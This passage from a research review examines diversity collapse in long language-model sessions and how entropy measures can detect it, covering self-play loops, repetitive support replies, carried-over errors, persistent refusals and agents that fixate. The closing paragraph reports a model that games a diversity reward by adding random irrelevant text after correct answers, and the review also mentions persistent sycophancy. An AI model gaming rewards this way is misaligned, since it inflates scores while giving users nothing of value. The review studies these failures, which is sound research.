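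In both of those studies, the models had gone through post-training, the tuning that turns a model trained only to continue text into an assistant. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) instead used two base models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, which have not had this tuning. The models were given no instructions, only a single opening sentence from a novel, a news article, Wikipedia, a scientific paper or a list written by GPT-4o. Mistral continued the sentence with up to 50 tokens, Llama continued Mistral's text, and they alternated until each had taken 25 turns.

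The researchers read the 50 conversations and judged that 35 fell into a loop. One began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of sentences that all started "I like to go to the local". Once a loop began, it usually lasted until the end. The other 15 did not loop, but some still stopped making sense, jumping abruptly to computer code, lists or numbers.

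Maiti and colleagues also built an automatic detector that marks a conversation as converged when the distance between consecutive outputs stays below a cut-off for three steps in a row. Cosine distance between embeddings gave a clearer signal than word overlap. Because the researchers chose the cut-offs to match their own labels, the detector doesn't independently confirm the 35.

In these conversations, each model received only the other's last output, so they are not quite sessions in the sense used here. A repetitive passage can fill the next model's entire input, leaving nothing else to continue. The 50-token limit also cut off many replies mid-sentence. Both the short context and the cut-off replies may make loops more likely than in an ordinary conversation.

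The best-known case of self-play settling into one pattern appears in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document that reports a model's tests at release). According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with an extremely small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

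The last stage would count as a collapse by almost any measure, because the range of words, meanings and moves narrows. It also fits the definition of an attractor better than the end regions of the debates do, because the same specific behaviours appear in nearly every session. Ko and Geiping saw something similar in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In one of their ten-turn debates between copies of the model, the copies went from discussing each other to writing short, symbolic lines, and they stopped arguing.

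Other models settle into different end states. According to Ko and Geiping, A. Bricknell found several distinct clusters of end states in DeepSeek-V3 in a 2026 project, and the input conversation predicted which one a session would reach.

### Small biases that build up

One explanation for the bliss state is that each copy returns its partner's tone slightly intensified. Ko and Geiping attribute this idea to the writer Scott Alexander. A small bias is enough because it compounds. If each reply were 5% warmer than the one before, the twentieth would be about two and a half times as warm as the first.

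The debates give this idea partial support. The exchange of compliments about school uniforms looks like such a build-up, and GPT-4o mini's average flattery score rose from 0.35 to 0.53 between the early and late turns. But Claude Haiku's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17, and Grok's fell from 0.35 to 0.15. When neither copy had a side to defend, each model's opinion settled at its own level of support instead of moving towards an extreme.

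A direct test also went against the idea that small biases build up. Kong and colleagues altered the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that a measure of its bias towards compliance fell by 58%, but the sessions levelled off as before. The test covered only one small model and one method, and eagerness to agree is only one of the biases that could build up. Kong and colleagues also compared the first and last 30 rounds of sessions with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All four models asked more questions in the later rounds, but three became warmer in tone while GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached. If small biases do build up, they probably differ between models.

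### Post-training

Post-training is a plausible cause because it makes models give less varied answers to single prompts. Different models also end up in different regions, which fits this explanation because developers tune their models in different ways. Differences in the original training data could also explain this pattern.

Post-training can't be necessary for every kind of collapse, because the two base models that Maiti and colleagues studied looped in 70% of conversations. Kong and colleagues also found the same levelling off in two community models, Cydonia-24B and Noromaid-20B, which other developers had tuned to refuse less. This is limited evidence, because removing safety restrictions does not undo the rest of post-training, and both models had been further tuned for role-play and creative writing.

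A better test would run a base model and its tuned version under the same protocol, since the base models looped by repeating themselves exactly, while the tuned models mostly narrowed without exact repetition. It's plausible that post-training affects which behaviours a session settles into, while some other process makes it settle.

### Copying from the context

Copying is the leading candidate for that process. Once a phrase has appeared several times in the history, a model becomes more likely to produce it again. Copying can happen without a conversation partner, and Kong and colleagues saw the same early movement and later slowing when a single model talked to itself.

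They looked for signs of copying by tracking words that were common or rare in the opening rounds of the transcripts. Nearly all the common words stayed in use over 200 rounds, while many of the rare ones disappeared. Some of this difference would arise even without any narrowing. A word that a model uses once every 40 rounds on average has a 37% chance of being absent from any given 40 rounds, while a very common word will almost never be absent. Shuffling the order of the messages would show how much of the loss is due to rarity alone.

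They also replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct to examine its induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make the model more likely to repeat what came next. In 759 cases where such a head had found a match, the model scored the old continuation an average of 3.9 higher than comparison tokens. These scores are logarithmic, so the old continuation was typically about 50 times as probable as a comparison token. It was the model's most likely next token in 61% of cases.

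This is good evidence that the model copies from its context in long conversations. The link to collapse is less certain, because the induction heads' tendency to attend to earlier text grew only slightly over the session (p = 0.038) and the analysis is correlational. Switching these heads off during a session, or cutting repeated passages from the history, would test whether copying causes the narrowing. Removing the long-term memory from GPT-4-mini did not restore variety, but that model could still copy from the most recent rounds.

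Kong and colleagues also draw an analogy with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that when each step depends only on the previous one, information about the starting point cannot increase. But losing that information is different from losing variety. Thoroughly shuffling a pack of cards erases the original order, yet leaves every order equally likely. The researchers offer the theorem only as a way of thinking about their results, and it gives no reason to expect a model's entropy to fall.

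## What happens in long sessions with people and in tool-using tasks

In ordinary use, a model regularly receives new input that could stop it repeating itself, such as when a user changes the subject, a command fails, or a simulation reports that stocks have fallen. Studies of emotional support, chatbot logs, maths problems and simulated resource management suggest that this input often isn't enough. However, most of these studies measured how much a model repeats itself overall. Only the simulations and one informal experiment followed models whose behaviour was varied at first and later lost that variety.

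None of these studies tracked behavioural entropy over a session. Two used entropy for other purposes, one as a training reward and one in a proof about repeated answers. The others counted repeated behaviours or errors, compared wording, or had someone read the transcripts.

### Support conversations

People seeking emotional support often raise new concerns as they talk, which gives a supporter reasons to change approach. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* tested whether models change approach by comparing 322 conversations between people and models with 50 between people. A classifier checked every sentence of the supporters' replies for ten tactics, including advice, information, questions, validation (telling someone that their feelings are reasonable) and self-disclosure.

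The main measure, "stickiness", is the probability that a tactic used in one reply appears again in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters, 0.50 for Llama-2-70B-Chat, 0.52 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies. They asked questions in 25% to 34%, while people asked questions in 42%. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, was almost the same for people (0.87) and models (0.86), so it would not have shown the difference.

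All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. The conversations were short, with about five model replies each. The paper describes the rigidity as compounding over a conversation, but it reports only one average over all pairs of consecutive replies, which can't show whether repetition increased from early to late turns.

The number of tactics in each reply explains part of the gap between people and models. If every reply used k of the ten tactics, chosen at random, a tactic from the previous reply would recur with probability k/10. The paper gives tactic counts for the human replies and for replies from a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in its training experiments.

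| Source of the replies | Tactics per reply | Recurrence expected by chance | Observed recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to be empathic | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Trained for empathy | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trained for empathy and a change of tactics | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Trained for empathy and entropy within each reply | 8.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

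Before training, Qwen3-4B exceeded the chance level by 0.10 and people exceeded it by 0.07. Most of the difference between 0.57 and 0.27 therefore comes from the model using more tactics in each reply. Human replies averaged 21 words and the model's averaged 75, so a fairer comparison would use replies of similar length.

Chance doesn't explain all the repetition in the recorded conversations, where the models were much more likely to use a tactic if their previous reply had contained it. For people, the previous reply made little difference. But some users may want advice throughout and others hardly any, which would produce the same pattern even if the model ignored its earlier replies. Shuffling the replies within each conversation would show how much of the pattern depends on their order.

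Users may notice the repetition. In 69 rated conversations, people were less willing to use the system again when stickiness was higher (correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). This was the only significant correlation of the eight tested, and it would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

### Training a model to change tactics

The study led to a training method called MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight candidate replies to the same conversation. Each receives a score for empathy and another for how far its mix of tactics departs from that of the preceding supporter reply:

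$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\,\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}$$

Here Q_t(k) is tactic k's share of the current reply, and P_{t−1}(k) is its share of the previous one. The score is zero if both replies have the same mix. It is large if the previous reply was all advice and the current one is all questions. The method caps the score at 5 so that extreme cases don't dominate.

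With Qwen3-4B, stickiness fell 26%, from 0.57 to 0.42. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was unchanged at 0.51. Training the smaller model for empathy alone had raised stickiness to 0.65, so the extra reward lowered it, but only enough to cancel that increase. A judge model's empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.75 to 4.67 for the larger model and from 3.60 to 4.54 for the smaller one.

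A prompt that defined the ten tactics, listed those already used and asked for others reduced stickiness just as much as training did, to 0.40 for both models. The prompted models' empathy ratings were 3.78 and 3.89, lower than with MINT, so the main advantage of training was that it combined varied tactics with higher ratings.

Rewarding entropy directly made repetition worse. One version of the training replaced the score for changing tactics with the entropy of the tactics within each reply. Qwen3-4B then used nearly nine of the ten tactics in every reply, and stickiness rose to 0.86. Entropy measured one reply at a time would have made this model look very varied, although its successive replies used almost the same tactics.

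All these tests used fixed transcripts, so the models replied to human conversations and never read their own earlier replies. The tests therefore can't show whether MINT would keep a model varied in a live session. A model can still repeat tactics without copying itself, since the two Qwen models had stickiness of 0.51 and 0.57 before training, about the same as the models in the recorded conversations. Much of the repetition in supportive chats may therefore be mode collapse.

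### Errors carried over from earlier replies

Copying from earlier replies causes problems in ordinary chats. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts or habits of style that spread from one reply to later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used t-SNE instead. The model carried a UMAP setting into the new code, where it caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code.

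To estimate how common this is, the researchers had GPT-5.2 answer 729 user turns from 150 logged ChatGPT conversations, with the original replies as its history. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged pollution in 14.3% of the responses, and 39.3% of the conversations had at least one flagged response. The pollution was mostly wrong content carried over from earlier replies. In the most common type, with 39 cases, the model stuck to the content or format of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Another 30 cases involved incorrect code, 27 involved false facts, and only 6 involved repeated patterns of reasoning or style.

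Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the context, rather than the content of the earlier replies, caused the pollution. For the 96 responses with the three common types of pollution, they replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no pollution in any of the new responses.

This result is less decisive than it looks. Once the earlier replies are removed, the model has no code or false facts from them to carry over, so the judge has little to find. The researchers also selected these responses for having errors, so some of the errors might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A second attempt with the history unchanged would show how many.

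Removing earlier replies often does little harm to quality. A judge model often rated responses written with one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies as good as, or better than, those written with the full text. Deleting the whole history made responses much worse. When users revealed a maths problem piece by piece, removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the accuracy it had lost. These results support removing or summarising earlier replies to limit carried-over errors, but the study didn't measure whether the responses also became more varied.

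### Refusals and false answers that persist

A model can also repeat a type of behaviour without repeating any content. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied refusals, false answers and sycophancy (going along with an answer the user suggests). They ran 100 conversations for each of three open models on each of six datasets, and recorded whether the behaviour occurred in each reply. Their measure of persistence adds two probabilities:

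$$S = P(\text{present} \mid \text{present}) + P(\text{absent} \mid \text{absent})$$

S is the sum of the chance that the behaviour recurs after a reply that contained it and the chance that it stays absent after a reply without it. If the previous reply makes no difference, S is 1. S averaged 1.31 overall, 1.57 and 1.59 on the two refusal datasets, and 1.13 and 1.12 on the two datasets for false answers.

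The published probabilities are enough to estimate entropies. On one refusal dataset, the models refused again after 90% of refusals and complied again after 67% of compliant replies. If those rates held throughout a session, 77% of replies would be refusals, and the entropy would be 0.78 bits. Knowing the previous reply would remove about 0.21 bits of uncertainty, leaving a conditional entropy of 0.57 bits. For false answers on the Natural Questions dataset, knowing the previous reply would remove only 0.01 bits.

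This kind of persistence does not imply that a session is narrowing. If the two probabilities stay constant, the mix of refusals and other replies soon settles, so it is the same at turn 15 as at turn 10. A study of diversity collapse would need to estimate the probabilities separately for early and late turns.

Much of the persistence may also come from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, and a model that refuses one dangerous request will probably refuse a similar one whatever its history. When they shuffled the questions, the persistence largely disappeared. They interpret this as evidence that history matters less when the topic keeps changing, but the similarity of neighbouring questions explains the result more simply.

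A further test helps separate the effect of earlier replies from the effect of similar questions. Simhi and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question after the behaviour had just occurred and after it had not, then compared the replies. For refusals, the two probabilities added up to 1.17 and 1.05, well below the averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main test. For sycophancy, the sums were 1.20 and 1.13, closer to the original 1.33 and 1.14. The comparison is rough because this test covered one model and only questions that had drawn both kinds of reply. Still, it suggests that earlier refusals have some effect of their own, but that similar questions account for most of their persistence.

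Two newer commercial models gave similar results, with S ranging from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. Simhi and colleagues did not test these models on refusals because the providers filter such requests themselves.

### Repeating a wrong answer

Some new input contains very little information. "Try again" indicates only that the last answer was wrong, and the model that Liu and colleagues had trained on single attempts often responded by repeating that answer.

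After such training, some other publicly available models lost less variety than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of distinct answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, from 57.6% to 51.7% for one with 7 billion, and from 34.0% to 24.3% for one with 0.5 billion. Each of these models had a different training method, so the figures don't show whether size affects the loss.

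Liu and colleagues then trained models on whole series of attempts. The model had up to five tries at a maths problem, with a message such as "try again" after each mistake. A correct answer earned less the later it came, and the model lost reward for repeating itself:

$$\text{Penalty} = \lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

E is the number of distinct answers in T attempts, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

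Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 88.5% of problems within five tries when trained on series of attempts, compared with 79.7% when trained on single answers. Training on series also improved results on eight other sets of questions, including general knowledge. Allowing ten attempts during training brought no significant further gain. The accuracy gain matters because a model could avoid the penalty by changing its answer at random.

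The share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training, but part of the increase could come from the model solving more problems at the first attempt. Such problems leave no room for repetition, so they would raise the percentage if it includes them. Counting only problems with at least two failed attempts would show how much better the model had become at changing its answer. The study was also limited to small models, with at most 7 billion parameters in its own training runs.

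### Agents that lose sight of a goal

The clearest examples of change during a session come from Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now old, on four simple simulations:

- harvesting a resource that regrows
- keeping one quantity close to a target
- keeping two independent quantities close to their targets
- collecting two resources, each worth less the more the agent has, with a penalty for imbalance

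At each of 100 steps, the model received the current state, its rewards and the full history, then output one or two numbers. Each model had ten runs.

Both models could usually keep one quantity on target, but when they had to manage two, they often started well and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity after it was already too high, and that quantity finished 227 units above its target of 100. Random changes moved both quantities at every step, so the model kept receiving new information.

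In a run of the fourth simulation, GPT-4o mini started by collecting five units of each resource, the balanced choice. It moved to four and six, then three and seven, and so on until it reached zero and ten at step 6. It repeated that choice for the remaining 94 steps, although the prompt had said that balance was beneficial. Claude 3.5 Haiku did much the same in another run, collecting only the first resource from step 11 to the end.

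Counting the actions in these runs gives very different entropies for behaviour that is equally repetitive. Endlessly repeating the same choice of zero and ten has an entropy of zero. In the harvesting simulation, GPT-4o mini fell into a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units, which has an entropy of 1.58 bits but a conditional entropy of zero, because each harvest determines the next. GPT-4o mini also increased its consumption of one resource by five units at almost every step in another run, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step. Nearly all of those actions are new when counted by exact amount, so an analyst would have to record the change from one amount to the next to detect the repetition.

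Low entropy would not prove failure here either, because an agent that did well by collecting five units of each resource at every step would also have an entropy of zero. Detecting the problem in these runs requires comparing the actions with the state of the simulation.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. The model may continue the pattern of its recent actions, fall back on maximising whatever it can, or struggle to keep track of several goals. The steady progression from five and five to zero and ten looks like the first, but they did not test any of the explanations. Removing the history would be an easy test, because the current state contains enough information for the model to choose sensibly. If its choices then stayed balanced, the history would be the likely cause.

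The study shows that a model can get stuck even when it receives new information at every step. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns by hand, chose examples to illustrate them, and reported no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded for all 100 steps. The loop rates that Duan and colleagues measured in terminal agents are a better guide to how often agents get stuck.

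### Kellogg's unattended runs

Tim Kellogg informally tested whether small additions to the context can keep a model from repeating itself when nobody is talking to it. His AI agent, Strix, wrote two accounts of the experiments, *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (2025) and *The Boredom Experiments*.

In the first test, GPT-4o mini received an open-ended prompt to follow its curiosity and ran for 30 iterations with no further input. The early outputs ranged over philosophy, fiction and mathematics. By about iteration 20, the model mostly proposed things it could explore, in much the same words each time. Strix gives a "collapse fraction" of 47% for this run. Adding a persona description with values and a communication style lowered the figure to 34% and worked better than adding the time or descriptions of the surroundings.

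Two other personas did not produce this benefit. One was 651 lines of memory from an agent that had been running for months, and the other was four invented lines. Both gave collapse fractions of about 47% to 49%, no better than the run without a persona. The outputs drifted towards different subjects, so the added memory may have affected which subjects the model ended up on without making its output more varied.

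These figures deserve little weight. The measure was TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones, so it misses ideas repeated in new wording. It is also unclear what the 47% means, because in the second account Strix gives 0.47 as the average similarity between consecutive outputs.

Both accounts compare a stuck model to a physical system that has reached equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy. This comparison is misleading for behavioural entropy, which is low when a model repeats itself.

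Later runs also contradicted an early conclusion that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, resist collapse better than dense models, which use all of it. When Kellogg and Strix compared two Qwen3 models, the mixture-of-experts model had one repetitive stretch and the dense model had none.

The most interesting result is that Qwen3-8B did not collapse in three runs when it could reason before answering. In three runs without reasoning, the collapse rate was "about 50%". That can't be a proportion of three runs, so it must measure something else, perhaps the share of messages. Reasoning might help a model detect its own repetition, but testing this would take many more runs and a measure of meaning as well as wording.

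## Deciding whether a fall in entropy is a collapse

Entropy rises and falls from window to window in any session, so an analyst who chooses a rule after seeing the curve can nearly always find a drop. It is safer to write the rule down before running the sessions.

### The procedure

1. Choose the categories, the window length, the estimator and the smallest fall that would matter to a user, and record them with a date.
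2. Run the same prompts without the history. Subtract any fall in this control from the fall in the full sessions.
3. Require the remaining fall to last for at least two windows and to persist until the session ends. It should appear in most sessions, and the whole confidence interval over sessions should lie above the chosen threshold.
4. Confirm the fall with a measure that makes different mistakes. Two scores computed from the same embeddings will share their errors, so human labels or a judge model are a better check on an embedding score.
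5. Have people rate early and late replies for quality without knowing which are which. If variety fell while quality rose, the model may have settled on what works.
6. Read transcripts from the sessions with the largest, the median and the smallest fall, and write down in plain words what the model keeps doing. If nobody can name the repetition, the result is an unexplained fall and not yet a collapse.

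The order matters because reading is persuasive. Someone who has just read three repetitive transcripts will find it hard to choose a neutral threshold.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A library wants an assistant to suggest events. The experimenter prepares 200 requests that make sense on their own, such as "Suggest an event for a wet Saturday in March", and runs them in the same order in twelve sessions. A judge model sorts each suggestion into one of eight types, including talks, workshops, films and quizzes. In the control, the assistant answers every request in a fresh context. Before the runs, the experimenter decides that a fall in entropy would not matter to the library if it were less than half a bit, the size of fall that cuts the effective number of types by about 30%.

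| Turns | With history | Without history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 41–80 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 81–120 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 121–160 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 161–200 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

*Invented average entropy of event types, in bits.*

With history, entropy falls by 1.2 bits, and the effective number of event types drops from about 6 to 2.6. In the control, entropy falls by 0.2 bits, so history accounts for 1.0 bit of the fall. The control ends with an effective number of 5.3 event types, twice as many as the full sessions.

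The falls due to history in the twelve sessions are 1.3, 0.8, 1.1, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.2, 0.7, 1.4, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.1 bits. A t-interval around their mean runs from 0.7 to 1.3 bits, and a bootstrap over whole sessions gives nearly the same range. The whole interval is above the half-bit threshold, as are the falls in ten of the twelve sessions.

The average entropy falls gradually over about 80 turns, but abrupt drops at different times in different sessions could produce the same slope. The experimenter therefore dates the drop in each session separately, using the first window in which the difference exceeds half a bit and remains above it. That window is turns 81–120 in three sessions and turns 121–160 in seven, while two sessions never meet the criterion. To date the drop more precisely, the experimenter could save the history every ten turns within that window and sample 50 continuations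 from each saved history.

Two people then compare pairs of suggestions without knowing which turns they came from. They find the same type of event in 20% of pairs from the first window and 45% of pairs from the last. They would accept 91% of early suggestions and 88% of late ones, so quality has barely changed. In the transcripts, the late replies propose a talk or a workshop for almost every request, including a request for a toddlers' event. The fall in entropy is therefore a diversity collapse, which usually begins between turns 81 and 160.

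Now suppose the control had also fallen from 2.6 to 1.4 bits. The curve with history would look the same, but the fall due to history would be zero. Perhaps the later requests all specified a small room and no budget, which left fewer types of event to suggest. The experimenter should report that the accumulated history did not narrow the replies.

However, an equal fall in the control doesn't prove that the requests allow only 2.6 types of event. The model may suggest a narrow range of events for small rooms even when the requests allow more, which would be mode collapse. Asking a few librarians to answer the late requests would help to show which explanation is right.

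### When a fall is what the task needs

On some tasks, a model's answers should converge on the right one. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types according to which differences a user would find meaningful. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country calls for no variety. A maths problem has one answer but allows several methods, and a request for a riddle calls for different creative elements. The entropy of final answers should therefore fall as a model works through a maths problem, but a fall in the entropy of its methods could be a real loss.

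The same issue arises with agents. Arigbabu writes that effective behaviour often begins with a broad search and narrows as evidence comes in. He suggests comparing trajectory entropy with outcome entropy, the entropy of the results over repeated runs. An agent that takes somewhat different routes to the same correct result is adapting to circumstances while remaining reliable. Outcome entropy is also zero for an agent that fails every time, so the analyst needs the success rate as well.

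A user can also narrow the topic deliberately. If the library's organiser writes "only outdoor events from now on" at turn 90, the later suggestions should become less varied.

The history-removed control is misleading in both cases. Removing the history removes the organiser's instruction, so the control keeps suggesting films and quizzes. The difference between the curves then looks like a collapse, although the model has only followed the instruction. Removing an agent's history also removes the evidence that justified its choice. Removing only the model's own replies avoids both problems. If the responses are still narrow, the user's instructions and the evidence are enough to explain the narrowing.

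### Alignment between speakers

Speakers tend to adopt each other's wording in ordinary conversation, and this can also look like a collapse. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews research on this tendency, including a 1987 experiment by Garrod and Anderson in which pairs of people playing a maze game settled on a shared way of describing locations. Later researchers called this alignment.

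Researchers separate alignment from habits that everyone shares by comparing speakers within a conversation and across conversations. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* takes each grammatical structure in the second half of a conversation and checks whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. It then makes the same check against a speaker from an unrelated conversation. For a structure of average frequency, the odds of a match were higher within the same conversation, by about 26% in telephone conversations and 22% in conversations between copies of GPT-4o. For Llama-3-8B, the paper gives two different coefficients, which imply increases of 44% and 66%.

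In the GPT-4o conversations, alignment was therefore about as strong as between people. Chatbot logs suggest a much larger difference between models and people when the measure is vocabulary. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed conversations between ChatGPT and its users in eight languages. For a word or type of word t, the measure is

$$\text{Conv}(t) = P(\text{reply contains } t \mid \text{message contains } t) - P(\text{reply contains } t)$$

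In English, this averaged 0.442 for ChatGPT over 100 common nouns, so a reply was 44 percentage points more likely to contain a noun when the user had just written it. Users responding to ChatGPT averaged 0.141, close to the 0.103 to 0.132 that Blevins found in conversations between people. On function words such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users 0.035.

Topic and length probably explain part of the gap in nouns. An answer to a question about a file will usually mention the file, whatever the model's style. The ChatGPT conversations also contained more than ten times as much text per exchange as the human ones, which left more room to reuse a word. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may differ.

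Alignment did not grow steadily during these conversations, which had between two and ten exchanges. Blevins fitted a trend to 32 series, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word. Only ten trends were significant, and they went in both directions. Blevins points out that a constant rate of alignment can still make two speakers more similar over time, because each adjustment adds to the last.

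Evidence on how people treat machines is mixed. *A model of rational interlocutors* cites a study of spoken dialogue in which people aligned their sentence structure less with the same partner when they believed the partner was artificial. A test with simulated users may therefore show more or less alignment than real use.

Two speakers can become more alike without either becoming less varied. Suppose a user writes only questions and a model writes only statements. If each moves halfway towards the other, both end up writing half questions and half statements. Their alignment has increased, and each speaker's entropy has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Alignment reduces a model's variety mainly when the user's language is narrow, so the analyst should plot the user's entropy next to the model's.

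A more direct check is to continue a saved history with a user message that introduces new terms and a new request. If the model adopts the new terms, alignment with the user's wording is a plausible explanation for the earlier repetition. If it keeps using the old phrases, it is probably repeating itself.

### Collapses that entropy misses

Entropy can also stay high while a session deteriorates. The simplest case is gibberish, such as the high-temperature output described earlier, which a quality rating detects. Raters should judge relevance as well as coherence, because comments can be fluent and varied but unrelated to the post, as on Moltbook.

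New wording for an old idea deceives any measure that counts words. To compare measures with human judgement, Jain and colleagues had 11 people label 105 pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not. They then correlated each measure with the majority vote:

| Measure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |
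| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Judge models told what counts as different | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.87 |

Judge models with task-specific instructions are the best check here, although their advantage is smaller for creative writing. People also agreed with each other least on the creative writing pairs (74% of the time). Each type of task had only 15 pairs, so these figures are rough.

Alternating loops keep entropy above zero, but comparing each reply with the previous two reveals them. Wang and colleagues plotted the difference between every pair of versions in a grid, where a two-step loop appears as a checkerboard. They found the pattern in other tasks besides paraphrasing. In repeated polishing, clarifying, rewriting in a formal style, and translating back and forth, similarity to the version two steps earlier ranged from 0.65 to 0.87. Sampling several continuations at one step can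 also reveal a loop. When Wang and colleagues did this, the samples became more alike as the loop developed, even though successive versions still differed.

Computing entropy within each session before pooling reveals the collapse when each session becomes repetitive in its own way, as happened with the model trained for diversity.

Steady topic drift can make a narrow model look varied. Suppose the library's assistant suggests only talks for 40 turns, then only workshops, and so on through five types. The whole session has an entropy of 2.32 bits, while every window has an entropy of zero. The distance from the opening would also keep growing. The analyst should therefore track variety within each window alongside distance from the start. Kong and colleagues read these measures together, taking a falling Vendi Score with a levelled-off distance to indicate narrowing, not just a change of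 topic. If the Vendi Score holds steady while the distance grows, the model has moved to new subjects without losing variety.

### Why no cut-off works everywhere

A single threshold for collapse won't work across tasks, because normal values depend heavily on the task. Pandey and colleagues' CORE score combines the entropy of a dialogue's themes or behaviours, the share of repeated phrases, and the similarity of consecutive turns. Higher scores mean more variety. The score averaged 0.247 in casual conversation, 0.163 in cooperative puzzles and 0.155 in competitive negotiations. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore flag the average cooperative dialogue but not the average casual one, even if neither had changed since its first turn.

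CORE's formula raises the share of non-repeated phrases to a power fitted to the dialogues themselves, so equal amounts of repetition can produce quite different scores. Across pairs of models in the cooperative setting, this exponent ranged from 1.51 to 2.41. If half the phrases are repeats, this part of the formula equals 0.35 with the lower exponent and 0.19 with the higher one.

Tasks also differ in how meaning changes over a conversation. Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale (2025), in *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, had models reach a consensus, explain something or hold a debate on 30 topics. They measured how closely each turn matched the meaning of other turns up to 20 places away. From these patterns, a simple classifier identified the task in 63% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's conversations, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the conversations about sports, meaning shifted fastest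 in debates and slowest when the models sought consensus. A cut-off tuned on debates could therefore misclassify ordinary consensus-building as a collapse.

Embedding thresholds don't carry over between models either. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared cosine similarity with human ratings of the same sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a rating of 0.763 with one embedding model and 0.189 with another. The paper then fitted an increasing curve from cosine to human rating for each model, after which one threshold selected pairs with nearly the same precision across models. The curve doesn't change the order of the pairs, so it can't correct the ranking if a model scores a contradiction above a paraphrase.

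The most defensible threshold is based on data from the system being tested. The developer can run ordinary sessions on the intended task, have people confirm that they are acceptable, and record how much entropy changes in each. An alarm can then flag any session where entropy changes more than it did in, say, 95% of the acceptable ones.

### Watching a live session

Live monitoring gives many chances for a false alarm. If each window of a healthy session has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and the windows are independent, a session of 20 windows has a 64% chance of at least one alarm. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces that chance to less than 5%. Real windows depend on one another, so the developer should measure the false-alarm rate on acceptable sessions instead of relying on this calculation.

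A live system also has no control running beside it. One solution is to run the control only after an alarm. The monitor takes the latest request that makes sense on its own and samples 50 replies to it with the session history and 50 without. This takes little compute if alarms are rare, and the user's session can continue in the meantime.

Arigbabu treats entropy as a way to help locate a change in behaviour, not to grade the agent, so an alarm is a reason to inspect the log. A rise in entropy may also deserve inspection, for example when an agent that normally uses one search tool suddenly starts calling many others.

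Early prediction would be more useful than detection, but the evidence that it works is weak. Kong and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of their simulations and predicted how far from its opening each session would eventually level off. The average error was 0.060. The final distances in their fifteen 1,000-round sessions had a standard deviation of only 0.056, so guessing their average would have been about as accurate.

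### When the score becomes a target

A diversity score is more trustworthy when nobody has trained the model to raise it. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, describe a model rewarded separately for correct maths answers and for varied responses. It learned to give the correct answer first and then add random or irrelevant text. Both rewards went up, but the extra text was useless to a reader.

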